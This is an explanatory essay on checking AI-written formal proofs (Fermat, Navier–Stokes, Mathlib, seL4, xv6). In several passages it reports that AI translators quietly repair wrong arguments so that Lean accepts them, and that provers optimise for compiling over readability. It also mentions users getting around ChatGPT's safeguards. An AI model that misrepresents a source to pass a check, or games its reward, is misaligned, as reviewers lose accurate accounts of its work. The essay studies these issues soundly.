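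Van Doorn warns about specifying an object too loosely or too tightly. His team defined the Leech lattice by listing its properties and having Lean pick a lattice that has them. One property is that every nonzero point is at least a certain distance from the origin. Without it, 24 lattices would qualify, and nobody could tell which one Lean had picked. If the team had kept the property but forgotten the word "nonzero", no lattice would qualify, because the origin is at distance 0 from itself. A complete formalization would catch this second mistake when somebody tried to prove that the lattice exists. Van Doorn's team had deliberately skipped all proofs, so Lean would have accepted the faulty definition.

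### What the lemmas in the Fermat proof say

If readers need to check only the top-level statement, the lemmas could in principle be almost anything. In *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, Asher (2026) examined what the lemmas actually are, using selected parts of the papers that Anthropic's agents had followed. For each part, one AI agent compared the published statements and constructions with the Lean code. Another checked the first agent's report against both, looking for false alarms and for code the first had missed. Asher published the comparisons side by side, with page numbers and links to a fixed version of the code, so that readers can check them.

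The proof follows the classical strategy, but some of its definitions and theorems differ from their namesakes. One example is the definition of a modular elliptic curve, the central idea in Wiles's argument. Take the curve y² + y = x³ − x². In the arithmetic of remainders modulo 2, it has four solutions. It also has four modulo 3 and four modulo 5. Subtracting 4 from each prime gives −2, −1 and 1. Now take a certain modular form of level 11, which begins

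q − 2q² − q³ + 2q⁴ + q⁵ + …

The coefficients of q², q³ and q⁵ are also −2, −1 and 1. Under the Lean definition, a curve is modular if some modular form matches it in this way at every prime that doesn't divide the form's level and where the curve doesn't degenerate.

Darmon, Diamond and Taylor, whose account the agents followed, define modularity geometrically. One of their equivalent conditions is that a standard curve built from modular forms maps onto the elliptic curve. Mathematicians have proved on paper that this is equivalent to matching numbers, but Asher did not find that theorem in the Lean code. The map therefore can't be obtained from the agents' result.

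Other parts of the proof are narrower than the originals. The Lean definition of what it means for the points of order p to come from a modular form covers only Frey curves, the curves that a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem would produce. It also requires only that certain numbers be congruent, whereas the paper requires two algebraic objects to be the same. Anthropic acknowledges that the agents proved Mazur's theorem, the Langlands–Tunnell theorem and Ribet's theorem only in the special cases the argument needs. Asher also found statements that closely match the papers, and some that he could not match conclusively. None of the differences he investigated was a mathematical error.

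None of this weakens the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, because the top-level statement doesn't mention modularity. The agents proved that the Frey curve has a certain property, and that a curve with this property leads to a contradiction. As long as both parts use the same property, the contradiction follows, whatever the agents called that property.

But nobody should cite the parts as if Lean had verified the classical theorems. Mathematicians also use Ribet's theorem for other equations, such as aᵖ + bᵖ = 2cᵖ, which lead to different curves. Lean would reject an attempt to apply a version that covers only Fermat's curves to these, but someone who reads that AI agents have formalized Ribet's theorem could still conclude that the agents checked all of it. The published proof of the general theorem could contain an error in a case that the agents never needed.

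### When people already believed the theorem

Before the formalization, Buzzard was 99.9% sure that the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was correct, and he writes on his Xena blog that most number theorists were 100% sure. If the formal proof removes all doubt, it raises his confidence by 0.1 percentage points.

He values the work for other reasons. It shows that AI systems can formalize thousands of pages of literature in days, so mathematicians may soon be able to check new research as it appears. He expects this to expose incomplete arguments and unstated assumptions. But such checking depends on the intermediate statements matching the papers, which a correct top-level statement doesn't guarantee.

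A formal proof matters far more for a new theorem found by an AI system, because readers start with much less confidence in it. If they had given the proof even odds of being right, a successful check raises their confidence by 50 percentage points. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI once considered an AI-written proof likely to be correct, then reconsidered after experts criticized it. There are also too many of these proofs for experts to referee. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts at once, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026).

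### Navier–Stokes, a new theorem found by AI

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly always stays smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that the speed can become infinite. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof roughly 88 hours after the effort began. Formalizing and checking it in Lean took another 17 hours.

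The written proof is 166 pages long, and *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) notes that mathematicians had not finished reviewing it when that paper appeared. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that the Lean check nevertheless gave mathematicians confidence in the result the day it was announced. The crucial job left for people was to check that the Lean statement was equivalent to the intended theorem.

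That takes more care for the theorem in OpenAI's paper than for Fermat's Last Theorem. The paper's theorem is about a fluid that starts at rest and moves under an outside force. The force is smooth at all times and the fluid's energy stays bounded, but the fluid's speed grows without limit as time approaches 1.

Each of these conditions matters. If the formal statement required the force to be smooth only before time 1, the theorem would be easy. One could choose almost any swirl that speeds up without limit while its energy stays bounded, put it into the equations, and define the force as whatever makes them balance. This force would usually become infinite at time 1. The achievement was to find a flow whose speed becomes infinite while the force driving it stays smooth.

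The official problem also requires a force under which no smooth fluid motion with bounded energy can continue forever. A proof that finds one motion that breaks down must therefore also rule out a second that starts the same way and never breaks down. A formal statement only that one motion breaks down would omit this requirement.

Even a correct formal statement may not be the one people care about most. The official problem has four versions, and solving any one resolves it. Versions A and B say that a fluid with no outside force always stays smooth. Versions C and D say that a fluid can break down when a smooth force acts on it. OpenAI proved C and D. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes the version with a force as less interesting and probably much easier than the one without. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic posted a proof that a fluid can break down without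 a force, along with about 600,000 lines of Lean. When the *Notes* appeared, he had not yet released the numerical part of the proof, so outsiders could not check all of it.

People can reduce the risk of a wrong top-level statement by agreeing on it before anyone has a proof to defend. According to *ProofVMM* (2026), one of Buzzard's criteria for accepting a major Lean proof is that its statement matches a trusted standard one. Google DeepMind's *Existence And Smoothness Of The Navier–Stokes Equation* gives Lean versions of all four official statements and explains its choices. For example, it uses a one-sided derivative in time because the problem begins at time 0 and the fluid's behaviour before then should not matter.

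A public statement can also be wrong. In January 2026, someone said they had solved the problem using a Lean statement from another public collection. Tomas Skrivan told the Lean community that he thought the statement was wrong. He pointed out that the code gave each solution a real-number, and therefore finite, end time. The official problem asks for solutions that last forever, and mathematicians have known for decades that smooth solutions exist for a short time.

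### A correct theorem with a different written proof

In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared OpenAI's written proof with its Lean code and found the same kind of mismatch that Asher found in the Fermat proof. One lemma in the written proof bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean theorem needs five. In the step that rules out a second fluid motion, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different argument.

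They explain how this happens with a much simpler example. Someone wants to show that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². That is wrong, since at x = 0 the original expression is 1 and the factored one is −1. When they asked a chatbot to turn this argument into Lean, it returned a valid proof using the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The chatbot had to keep revising until Lean accepted the result, which favored repairing the argument over preserving the mistake.

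A Lean proof therefore doesn't certify the paper that comes with it. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct. They say that OpenAI's written proof needs the same scrutiny as any other, though they don't say it is wrong. The *Notes* describe them as disputing whether the formal statement captures the informal one, but their Navier–Stokes examples all concern steps inside the proof.

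They also prove that no program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing, and that the task is even harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will stop. This rules out an automatic translator that works perfectly on all texts. People can still check a particular statement, and a project with a formal top-level statement needs them to check only that one.

*What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) describes a tool for people who do want to check the rest. The tool searches a project for the Lean theorem that best matches each theorem in a paper, then checks whether the Lean proof is complete.

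### How often AI systems misstate theorems

Several studies have measured how often a formal statement differs in meaning from the original text. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) found at least one such mismatch in 19% of an AI system's translations of graduate-level analysis. One of its examples is the standard theorem that a continuous function on a compact set (on the number line, one that is bounded and includes its endpoints) reaches a maximum. Lean accepts two plausible but wrong translations of this theorem as well-formed statements. One omits the condition that the set is not empty, which makes the theorem false, and the other is trivially true and has nothing to do with maximums.

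*Beyond Compilation* (2026) tested eight systems on 227 university-level statements. The best-equipped, an agent with access to Lean and other tools, produced well-formed Lean for 87.2% of them, but only 57.7% also passed review by two AI judges. Those judges agreed with the majority of human reviewers 91.5% of the time and tended to be too strict, so the true figure is probably somewhat higher. Lean's error messages helped the agent produce many more well-formed statements, but nearly half of the additional ones had the wrong meaning.

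Newer models are much better. One of the judges accepted 83% of the statements from GPT-6 Astra and from Claude Opus 5.5, but only 21% from the older GPT-5.2 working without tools.

*Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) describes a way to detect some translation errors without a judge. If a problem has one numerical answer, and Lean accepts a proof that the answer is 3 and another that it is 5, the formal statement must be wrong. This happened for 1.8% of the problems that GPT-5.6 Sol had translated, and for 5.4% in a test of other translation systems. These figures are minimums, because many wrong statements still have only one provable answer. Two AI judges who were not told about the conflicting proofs both rated 7.6% of the flagged statements as faithful, but reversed those verdicts once they were told.

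Translation is less reliable when the original is wrong. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean one step at a time. Experts judged that it misrepresented 2% of the correct steps and 18% of the incorrect ones, often because it fixed the student's mistake to get the Lean code to compile.

Even established collections of formal statements contain errors. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found that a widely used test for AI provers contained 16 problems that nobody could solve as written. The causes included missing brackets and use of the wrong Mathlib function.

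If AI agents had misstated 17% of the 29,511 theorems in the Fermat proof, about 5,000 would be wrong. The real number is probably much lower, because the agents reviewed one another's statements and the theorems had to fit together. Even so, someone who wanted to use those theorems individually would have to check the meaning of each one, while a reader who only wants to know whether the agents proved Fermat's Last Theorem has to check three lines about whole numbers.

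## What remains once the theorem is proved: understanding, reuse and upkeep

Number theorists already believed Fermat's Last Theorem, so they wanted more from formalizing it than a correct proof. They also wanted an explanation people could follow, general results they could use to prove other theorems, and code that would keep working as Lean and Mathlib change. Lean certifies none of these three, so they are part of the project's residue.

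The kernel can accept two proofs of the same theorem that differ in how much work they save the next person. The four-node blueprint proves that √2 is irrational, but anyone who wants the same result for √3 has to start again with a lemma about multiples of 3. Mathlib proves that the square root of every prime is irrational and derives the case of √2 in one line.

### Claude's assessment of its own proof

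About two weeks after the agents finished the Fermat proof, Claude answered questions about how the proof compared with the Imperial College project's Lean code and what might keep it out of Mathlib. Anthropic published two passages from the answers. Claude wrote that the same kernel checks both, so they don't differ in correctness. Its own work was a finished proof in 60,474 files, about two for each theorem, while the Imperial code was an unfinished library that people had written for others to read, reuse and maintain.

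This assessment comes from the model that wrote the proof, so it isn't independent. But it is unflattering, and anyone can reproduce most of its figures by counting in the public code.

By Claude's count, about 40% of the theorem statements in the proof files appear word for word in at least one other file. About a fifth of the lines in those files are exact copies of code elsewhere in the project. The whole proof has six times as many lines as Mathlib, so the copies are roughly as long as Mathlib. One basic lemma appears in more than 300 files.

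Claude attributes the repetition to each theorem being proved in isolation, which let dozens of agents work at once without interfering with one another. They could search Prove2Me for theorems that other agents had posted, but many of the repeated statements were probably small helper lemmas inside proof files, which were harder to find. An agent that needed something like `even_of_even_sq` could prove it again faster than it could look for another agent's version. Proving a lemma correctly 300 times does not make the theorem any less sound.

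It does make the code harder to read, and so does the lack of comments. The agents' notes had mixed mathematics with bookkeeping, so the team removed them all before publishing the code. Many helper lemmas have machine-generated names. Claude compared several features of the code with Mathlib's.

| | Agents' Fermat proof | Mathlib |
|---|---|---|
| Files longer than 1,500 lines | More than 900 | 2 |
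| Exceptions to the limit on computation | In about 11,700 files | 5, each for one declaration |
| Explanations of definitions and major theorems | None in the code | Required |

Lean limits the computation for each step and stops when a step takes too long. Some files in the Fermat proof raise this limit to 2,000 times the default, and others remove it.

The theorems are also narrow, because the agents proved only the cases they needed. They still had to build many objects that Mathlib lacks, including modular curves and their Jacobians. Claude suggested that people could use its files as a worked reference, without copying them, to develop general versions of these objects for Mathlib.

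### Keeping a proof working

Lean and Mathlib change often, and a change can break a proof even though the theorem is still true. Suppose Mathlib renamed `Nat.even_pow`, which the short proof of `even_of_even_sq` uses. The proof would stop compiling until someone corrected the name, and a project with 300 copies of the proof would need 300 repairs instead of one.

Some breakages are harder to diagnose. Many Lean proofs use `simp`, a tactic that simplifies an expression with every suitable lemma on a long list. When Mathlib adds a lemma to the list, `simp` may simplify the expression further, and the next line of the proof may no longer fit the result. The files of the Fermat proof begin with generated code that switches off some of these lemmas, and this code makes up 31% of the project by size.

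Even with this precaution, moving the proof from Lean 4.30 to 4.33, along with the matching version of Mathlib, changed 7,620 of the 29,511 proof files (26%), and 5,672 of those needed individual repair. A project can avoid such work by staying on an old version of Lean, where its proof remains valid, but then other people can't easily combine it with newer mathematics.

These figures also count in the proof's favour, because the whole update was finished within about two weeks of the original run despite thousands of broken proofs. A few volunteers could not manage upkeep on this scale, but AI agents may be able to, as long as somebody keeps paying for it.

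In a Lean community discussion in February 2026, one participant asked whether and how a copy of Mathlib would collapse if AI systems kept adding poorly written proofs and also did all the maintenance. The participant knew that many people thought this was a bad idea, but had no coherent argument against it.

Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin have proposed a library along these lines called "merely true". It would accept any AI-written proof that compiled, without human review. With each new version of Lean, it would delete every file that no longer compiled and leave agents to restore the missing ones. The blogger thequantummilkman, in *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, likes the proposal but worries that large parts of the library would regularly vanish, and suggests replacing each broken proof with `sorry` instead. The Fermat proof supports this objection, because its final theorem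 depends on all 29,511 theorems. Under the deletion rule, a single broken file would remove Fermat's Last Theorem from the library until an agent restored that file.

Tau Ceti, an AI-written library that organizations behind Lean and Mathlib are incubating, maintains its files. A program checks every hour for a newer version of Mathlib. Agents then fix whatever the update breaks, and the library adopts the new version only after all its checks pass. People write the roadmaps for what to formalize, and agents write the code. Other agents review it, following human-written instructions to look for mistranslated or trivial statements and for proofs that only move a difficulty elsewhere.

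### What the Imperial project still promises

On his Xena blog, Buzzard acknowledges that Anthropic's proof goes much further than the one he promised his funder. But he also promised to contribute to Mathlib, and he is still adding fundamental objects from modern number theory to it. "Perhaps most importantly", he promised a dynamic document that lets people explore the modern proof. He thinks Anthropic is unlikely to produce one, because the company will feel that its job is done.

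Anthropic published explanatory material along with the code. *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* mentions a written walk-through of the proof, and the repository has a guide to how strong each named result is. Anthropic also gave Buzzard a set of web pages, which he finds easier to explore than the Lean files. These materials help readers follow the 1990s argument, but they can't explain the modern proof, which the agents didn't formalize.

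Part of the Imperial project's advantage also has yet to be realized. *Fermat's Last Theorem Blueprint* is already a nonlinear document with many chapters, but the project doesn't expect to complete its first phase until 2029. For now, the proof it describes in readable form is incomplete, and readers who want a complete proof have to use one that is hard to read.

### Mathlib's queue and its rules on AI

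People propose changes to Mathlib through pull requests, which others review. Mathlib had just under 2,000 open pull requests in September 2025, according to the Lean community's *How to contribute to mathlib*. A year later it had around 3,000, more than 600 of them active in the review queue, The Next Web reported.

Anyone may review a Mathlib pull request, and any of the library's 60 official reviewers can recommend it, but only the 28 maintainers among them can accept it. According to Rothgang's slides, Mathlib requires review to keep out malicious code, maintain quality, teach newcomers and spread knowledge of the code among the people who will look after it.

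He advises newer contributors to work up to pull requests of 100 to 200 lines. The Fermat proof has about 10.5 million lines, excluding generated boilerplate. At 200 lines each, that would be 52,500 pull requests, or 875 per reviewer. Removing the repetition would help, but someone would have to do that first, and general versions of the theorems would need new proofs.

Mathlib lets contributors use AI, but they must disclose which tools they used and how, vouch for all the code, and understand everything an AI system wrote. They may not use AI to write comments on GitHub or Zulip, and Mathlib labels AI-generated pull requests. The contribution guide warns that as of March 2026 AI-written code failed to meet the library's standards "by a large margin". It calls submitting such code without learning Lean counterproductive, because the maintainers put in more effort than the result is worth.

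The rule about understanding would exclude the Fermat proof even if its style were perfect, since nobody has read its 13 million lines closely enough to vouch for them. The Next Web also reports that Mathlib doesn't currently accept AI reviews. Better provers can therefore only lengthen the review queue. Rothgang worries that poor AI submissions, even well-meant ones, will burn out reviewers. His August 2026 slides list further policy changes as under discussion.

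In another Lean community discussion, Commelin gave a different reason for caution. AI systems produce code that looks useful and polished whether or not it is, so a reviewer can't learn much from its appearance. He wants other projects to use such code heavily before it is considered for Mathlib.

### Can the tidying come later?

One side of the dispute treats a checked proof as a sound base for later work. Once Lean has accepted a proof, people or agents can rewrite it boldly, because Lean will reject any version that no longer proves the theorem. Anthropic expects mathematicians to publish a formal proof together with an explanation that people can understand, and doesn't think the proof should replace the explanation. Tau Ceti's organizers argue that "getting there first" with something correct and reusable doesn't stop others from turning it into a better library. Anyone preparing a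 contribution to Mathlib may adapt Tau Ceti's code.

Explanations of some formal proofs have followed quickly. Two days after the Fermat proof was released, Asher published an AI-assisted comparison of it with the original papers. Cureton and colleagues released an interactive map of the classification proof alongside the code, with a list of errata and a paper on the gap in Walter's argument. Axiom's mathematicians then found a shorter way to close that gap, so in this case a finished formal proof helped people understand the mathematics better.

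The code can also get much shorter. Anthropic's second Fermat proof, from November, is one-seventh as long as the first. But the agents started with very few of the first proof's lemmas, so the run doesn't show that the original is easy to tidy.

People are also reusing AI-written Lean, as Axiom did with the Tsinghua team's code. Reservoir's *TauCeti* lists nine packages that depend on Tau Ceti, but this count overstates how widely people use it, because two are versions of the same algebra project and another is a test for AI provers.

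Ilin and Nugent (2026), in *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part*, tested whether agents can turn a finished proof into a good library. Their semi-autonomous agents had formalized Grothendieck's vanishing theorem, a result in algebraic geometry, with no `sorry` left. An expert review found serious problems with the definitions, the generality of the theorems, the file organization and the lemmas other people would use to build on the work. The agents revised and compressed the code in response, and Ilin and Nugent obtained a second expert review.

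The agents dealt well with local comments that a program could check, but they were still weak at choosing definitions and at designing a set of lemmas for other people to use. This is only one project, but Birkbeck had noticed the same weakness in Gauss's sphere-packing code. Fixing a poor definition late also takes a lot of work, because every theorem that mentions it may need a new proof.

*Proof-Refactor* (2026) describes a system built on Claude Code that tries to do some of this work automatically. The system picks out parts of a long proof that might be useful elsewhere, designs and proves general helper lemmas for them, and rewrites the original proof to use those lemmas. On AI-written proofs of competition problems, it produced more readable code and made better use of existing mathematics than the baseline did. But competition problems rarely need new definitions, so these tests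 don't cover the agents' main weakness.

The system's developers also point out that provers write such code because they are rewarded mainly for proofs that compile. There is no equally reliable automatic measure of whether a proof is readable or reusable. The most reliable measures are based on length, which is a poor substitute. The shortest proof that √2 is irrational would cite Mathlib's theorem, and a reader would learn nothing from it about even numbers.

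Shorter code isn't always faster to check. *Lean Pool* (2026) describes a shared archive of formal mathematics that AI systems maintain. Compressing proofs across the whole archive cut its build time by only 3.3%. In another set of changes, contributors shortened proofs and reduced the memory that Lean needed, but the build took longer. Each result comes from a single comparison, so small differences may be noise.

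thequantummilkman suggests a score that combines length, style warnings and build time, and accepting only changes that improve it. But the blogger expects that the code with the best score would turn out to be strange in ways nobody had foreseen. Other people could adjust the formula, but they would first have to agree on what they wanted from the library. Someone who needs fast builds and someone who wants to learn the proof may prefer different versions.

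### When understanding was the point

The other side of the dispute holds that a proof matters mainly for what people learn from it. Tau Ceti's own documentation quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." In a Lean community discussion in November 2025, Tao drew on Thurston's work to distinguish two valuable outputs of mathematics, proofs and the understanding that normally comes with them. A mathematician usually has to understand an argument to find it and write it down, but a machine can produce the proof without anyone learning anything.

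Formalizing a known theorem can still teach people a lot. The Imperial team learned that a published lemma from 1965 was probably false, and the Freiman–Ruzsa volunteers learned how to work together on a proof that few of them fully understood. If agents do all the work, people may still get the corrected theorem, but they don't get the practice. Tau Ceti's organizers accept this limit. They leave curation and clarity to human-written libraries, and doubt that building their own library will teach them much about using Lean. They do expect people to learn how to write good roadmaps, which requires expertise in every area of mathematics the library covers.

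A finished proof may also discourage people from producing a better one, as Avigad feared would happen to the sphere-packing project. People could then lose interest in finishing a readable proof, even if nobody wants to read the correct one that already exists.

The evidence so far is mixed. The sphere-packing team kept working on its code after the announcement, and Buzzard is continuing too, but he has a grant that pays him to do so. Most volunteers have no such support. People who decide not to start a project rarely announce it, so the loss of those projects would be hard to measure.

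Tau Ceti's rules are meant to reduce the damage. Researchers can register a project on recent mathematics, and the organizers will keep the relevant results off their roadmaps. They won't do this for foundational material, which they think too many people need. Students get stronger protection. If a student needs a result to have no other formalization, the organizers will try to accommodate them, and are prepared to delete code already in the library. The organizers maintain that an AI-written version shouldn't get in the way of a better human one, but they recognize that for a student it sometimes does.

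## Why theorems are the favourable case, and what changes outside mathematics

The people and agents who formalized Fermat's Last Theorem and the classification of finite simple groups had five advantages:

- Mathematicians agreed on what the goal meant, and could state it briefly.
- Combining the parts lost nothing, because a valid proof from true lemmas gives a true theorem.
- The lemmas affected one another only through their statements.
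- Checking a proof cost far less than finding one.
- Somebody had already published a proof to follow, even if it contained mistakes.

Few other tasks have all five. Suppose a city asks AI agents to design a flood barrier and wants a certificate for each part of the design. "Protect the city from flooding" doesn't specify the flood height, the districts to protect or the budget. Somebody has to choose these before anyone can certify the design, and if they choose badly, the city gets valid certificates for a barrier its residents didn't want.

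Outside mathematics, many of the parts will be estimates. If ten estimates each have a 95% chance of being right and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is about 60%. Claims about what is true in most cases may not combine into a valid argument at all. Most prime ministers are members of parliament, and most members of parliament have never been prime minister, but it doesn't follow that most prime ministers have never been prime minister.

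The parts can also affect one another in ways nobody wrote down. The gates and the pumps may each pass their tests and then fail together because one storm cuts the power to both. In a keynote abstract published by seL4 (2026), Anjana Rajan, a former White House cybersecurity official, warns that a software system may likewise remain unpredictable even when each component behaves exactly as proved.

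The next problem is checking, because nobody can test the barrier against a century of storms before paying for it. AI provers make thousands of attempts and keep those that pass, which is practical only when each check is quick and reliable.

The fifth advantage, having a known proof, matters least to the certificate because it mainly makes planning easier. AI systems have proved some theorems without a published proof to follow, and Lean checked those proofs in the usual way.

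### seL4, an operating-system kernel with a proof

Software is a good test of this list. A program is already a formal object, so people can prove theorems about it, but it runs on a physical machine.

The kernel is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps programs from interfering with one another. seL4 is a very small kernel, used in drones and electric cars. In 2009 its developers used Isabelle, another proof assistant, to complete a machine-checked proof that its C code follows its specification.

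In *seL4*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe three versions of the kernel. An abstract specification of 4,900 lines defines what the kernel may do, and an executable specification of 13,000 lines adds how it does it. The third version is the C code that computers run, which has 8,700 lines. The top-level theorem is that the C code refines the abstract specification, meaning that the specification allows everything the C code does.

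For example, the kernel chooses which thread (a strand of execution within a program) runs next. The abstract specification lets it pick any thread that is ready to run, or none. The C code always picks a ready thread with the highest priority, which the specification permits, so the code refines the specification. If the code could pick a thread still waiting for data, the proof would fail.

To prove refinement, the team defined a relation R that matches states of the program with states of the specification. Suppose R matches program state s with specification state σ. If the program can step from s to s′, the specification must be able to step from σ to some σ′ that R matches with s′. Once this holds for every kind of step, it holds for any sequence of steps. The team first proved that the executable specification refines the abstract one, and then that the C code refines the executable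 one. These results combine without loss, as two lemmas do, so the C code also refines the abstract specification.

Software therefore still has the second advantage, and Isabelle provides the fourth, but the first is weaker. Nobody had to revise the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem while proving it, whereas the abstract specification, which is more than half as long as the C code, had errors at the start. The first stage of the proof led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one, and about half of these changes related to bugs in the algorithms or design.

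*seL4* (Heiser, 2026) points out that no proof can show that a specification has every property people expect, because the expectations are informal. The seL4 team could still prove some of those properties separately, for instance that the specification prevents one program from changing another's data without permission.

Software loses the third advantage most. The kernel keeps its waiting threads in linked lists, and in C a faulty instruction almost anywhere could overwrite one of the links. The team therefore had to show that no part of the kernel damages the lists, including parts unrelated to scheduling. It proved about 80 such invariants, facts that must stay true whatever the kernel does. These proofs took 80% of the effort in the first stage, and the refinement argument took the other 20%.

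Late changes took a lot of work for the same reason. One new feature altered less than 5% of the code but broke important invariants, and repairing the proof took about a person-year. Heiser reports that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size. Verifying ten separate modules would ideally take a tenth of the work of verifying one large piece, but seL4's functions depend on one another too much to separate this way.

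### What the seL4 proof assumes

A theorem about whole numbers is about the numbers themselves. The seL4 theorem is about a mathematical model of a computer, and it applies to a real one only as far as the model is accurate. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists where it might not be:

- About 340 lines of assembly code, which handle entry to the kernel and direct access to hardware, are correct.
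- The hardware works as the model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- The kernel manages the processor's caches correctly.
- About 1,200 lines of start-up code have put the kernel into a consistent initial state.
- No other device overwrites the kernel's memory.

The proof that secrets don't leak also covers only the channels in the model. The model leaves out timing, as the developers know, so a program may be able to learn something about another program's secrets from how long an operation takes.

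The kernel's history shows how much these assumptions matter. According to the seL4 project, nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code since 2009, despite constant testing and more than a decade of use. In the same period, the developers found small defects in every kind of unverified code in the kernel, including the start-up code, and in their assumptions about the hardware and compiler.

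The set of unproved assumptions can shrink. The original seL4 proof relied on the compiler, which turns C into machine code, being correct. For some processors, an automatic tool now checks the compiler's output instead.

### xv6, a kernel verified with AI agents

The original seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, nine of them spent on tools and libraries. In 2026, Kaashoek and Zeldovich at MIT verified a kernel of similar size in 102 days, that of xv6, a small operating system written for teaching. Claude agents wrote the proofs (*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, 2026).

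Their main theorem limits what can appear on the screen. If a user types `echo hello world`, the system may print only `hello world` or one of a few listed error messages, regardless of how the eight processor cores interleave their work or when the power fails. The theorem covers several other commands, but it doesn't guarantee that the system will print anything. A kernel that froze at once would satisfy it, so the researchers also ran xv6 to check that it responds.

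| | seL4, original proof | xv6 |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 8,700 lines of C | 6,657 lines of C and assembly |
| Required behaviour | 4,900 lines, covering every kernel operation | 1,600 lines, covering what the screen may show |
| Proof | 200,000 lines | 1.6 million lines, a fifth of them generated by tools |
| Processor cores | 1 | 8 |
| Start-up code | Assumed correct | Proved |
| Work | 20 person-years | 2 people for 102 days |

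Even if both researchers worked every day, they spent less than seven person-months. Their Claude subscriptions cost under $3,000, which understates the cost of the computing. At the list price The Next Web applied to the Fermat proof, the agents' output alone would have cost about $12,000. The project was still very cheap for a verified kernel.

Checking the whole development takes 81 minutes on a 24-core machine. Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated the proof 26 times for new versions of xv6, and the median update took 35 minutes of agent time. Most of these updates only shifted addresses in the machine code, so they were much easier than the change that took the seL4 team a person-year.

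The work exposed ten bugs in the kernel, one of which came from an unplanned interaction between parts. Ordinary programs and the kernel's own error messages both wrote to the same serial port. Each checked that the port's queue had room and then added a byte. If there was room for only one byte, both could see the space before either wrote, and the queue would overflow. The agents had proved each path correct on its own. Rocq, the proof assistant they were using, rejected the result only when the researchers tried to combine the two proofs, because both assumed sole control of the queue.

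The researchers also had no published proof to follow, so they had to find the intermediate specifications by trial and error, which took a lot of time. Several times an agent added lemmas for days without getting closer to the goal, and the researchers threw its work away and started again with a more precise request. Three parts of the proof took three attempts each. The agents wrote proofs well but were poor at finding useful abstractions, the same weakness that mathematicians had noticed in AI-written Lean libraries. In total, the two researchers typed 6,058 prompts, or about 160,000 words.

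### Security software that passed every proof

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) reports on a larger collection with weaker guarantees. AI agents wrote nearly all of its 77,700 lines of security software, including encryption and secure messaging, in the SPARK language. An automatic prover then established 49,280 facts about the code. For one encryption scheme, Philipp supervised the agents for about six hours, while a junior developer had needed six weeks for something comparable. Based on this single comparison, the agents reduced human work by a factor of about 40, or 20 counting the time spent reviewing the code and preparing instructions for the agents.

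For most of the collection, the prover showed only that the code never crashes in certain ways, such as by reading outside an array, not that it computes the right thing. In one program for secure remote login, an agent had to derive encryption keys by combining four pieces of data in a fixed order, and it swapped two of them. The program still passed every proof, because nobody had written down the correct order as something to prove. It appeared to connect to another computer until the first encrypted message came out as nonsense. Testing against an independent program caught the error.

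### Can AI make certification affordable everywhere?

David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others want to extend guarantees like these to AI systems that act in the world. Their proposal, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, requires a mathematical model of how the system affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that certifies that the system meets the specification according to the model.

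They argue that testing cannot replace this. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, but users got around its safeguards within a day. They also point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better engineering theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

The obvious objection in 2024 was the effort required, since verifying even a small kernel had taken years. Dalrymple was then directing a programme on the idea at ARIA, a British research funder. The programme later cancelled its plan to fund specialized AI systems for this work because, according to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), ordinary frontier models were improving so fast that Dalrymple expected them to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. Ammann's revised plan for the programme, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026),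 moves £18 million into tools that would let many agents produce verified software, hardware and control systems.

Recent projects support those who were optimistic about the effort proofs would take. Besides xv6 and Philipp's collection, agents have written a verified memory manager for the programming language OCaml, with more than 100,000 lines of code and proofs, according to F*'s *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming*. Lean (2026) quotes Son Ho, who works on Microsoft's cryptography library: "We are verifying code faster than we can write it."

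Sceptics reply that specifying what people want and modelling the physical world have always been harder than proving things. Ammann largely agrees, and writes that as agents take over the proofs, trust rests increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, so people need better ways to examine both.

In the xv6 project, for example, there are about 25,800 lines of definitions to examine behind the main theorem, not counting standard libraries and the stored program itself. That is nearly four times the length of the kernel. Only 1,600 of those lines describe what the screen may show, and almost all the rest describe the computer.

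Kaashoek and Zeldovich took most of that description from a formal model published by the organization behind the RISC-V processor design. They added the memory, the disk and other devices, then ran 77 tests to compare the combined model with an emulator, a real circuit board and a simulated processor. They found 35 discrepancies. Many were harmless, but their model of the disk always completed requests in the order it received them, while the emulated disk sometimes changed the order. Rocq could not detect this, because the proof was valid for the disk in the model. The researchers corrected the model and had the affected proofs redone.

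A proof can expose a mistake in a model if the mistake makes the theorem false. The agents got stuck on one part of the xv6 proof because the official processor model contained a bug that could bring back a memory setting the kernel had deleted. If a mistake in the model makes the theorem easier to prove, people have to find it by testing the model against the real system it describes.

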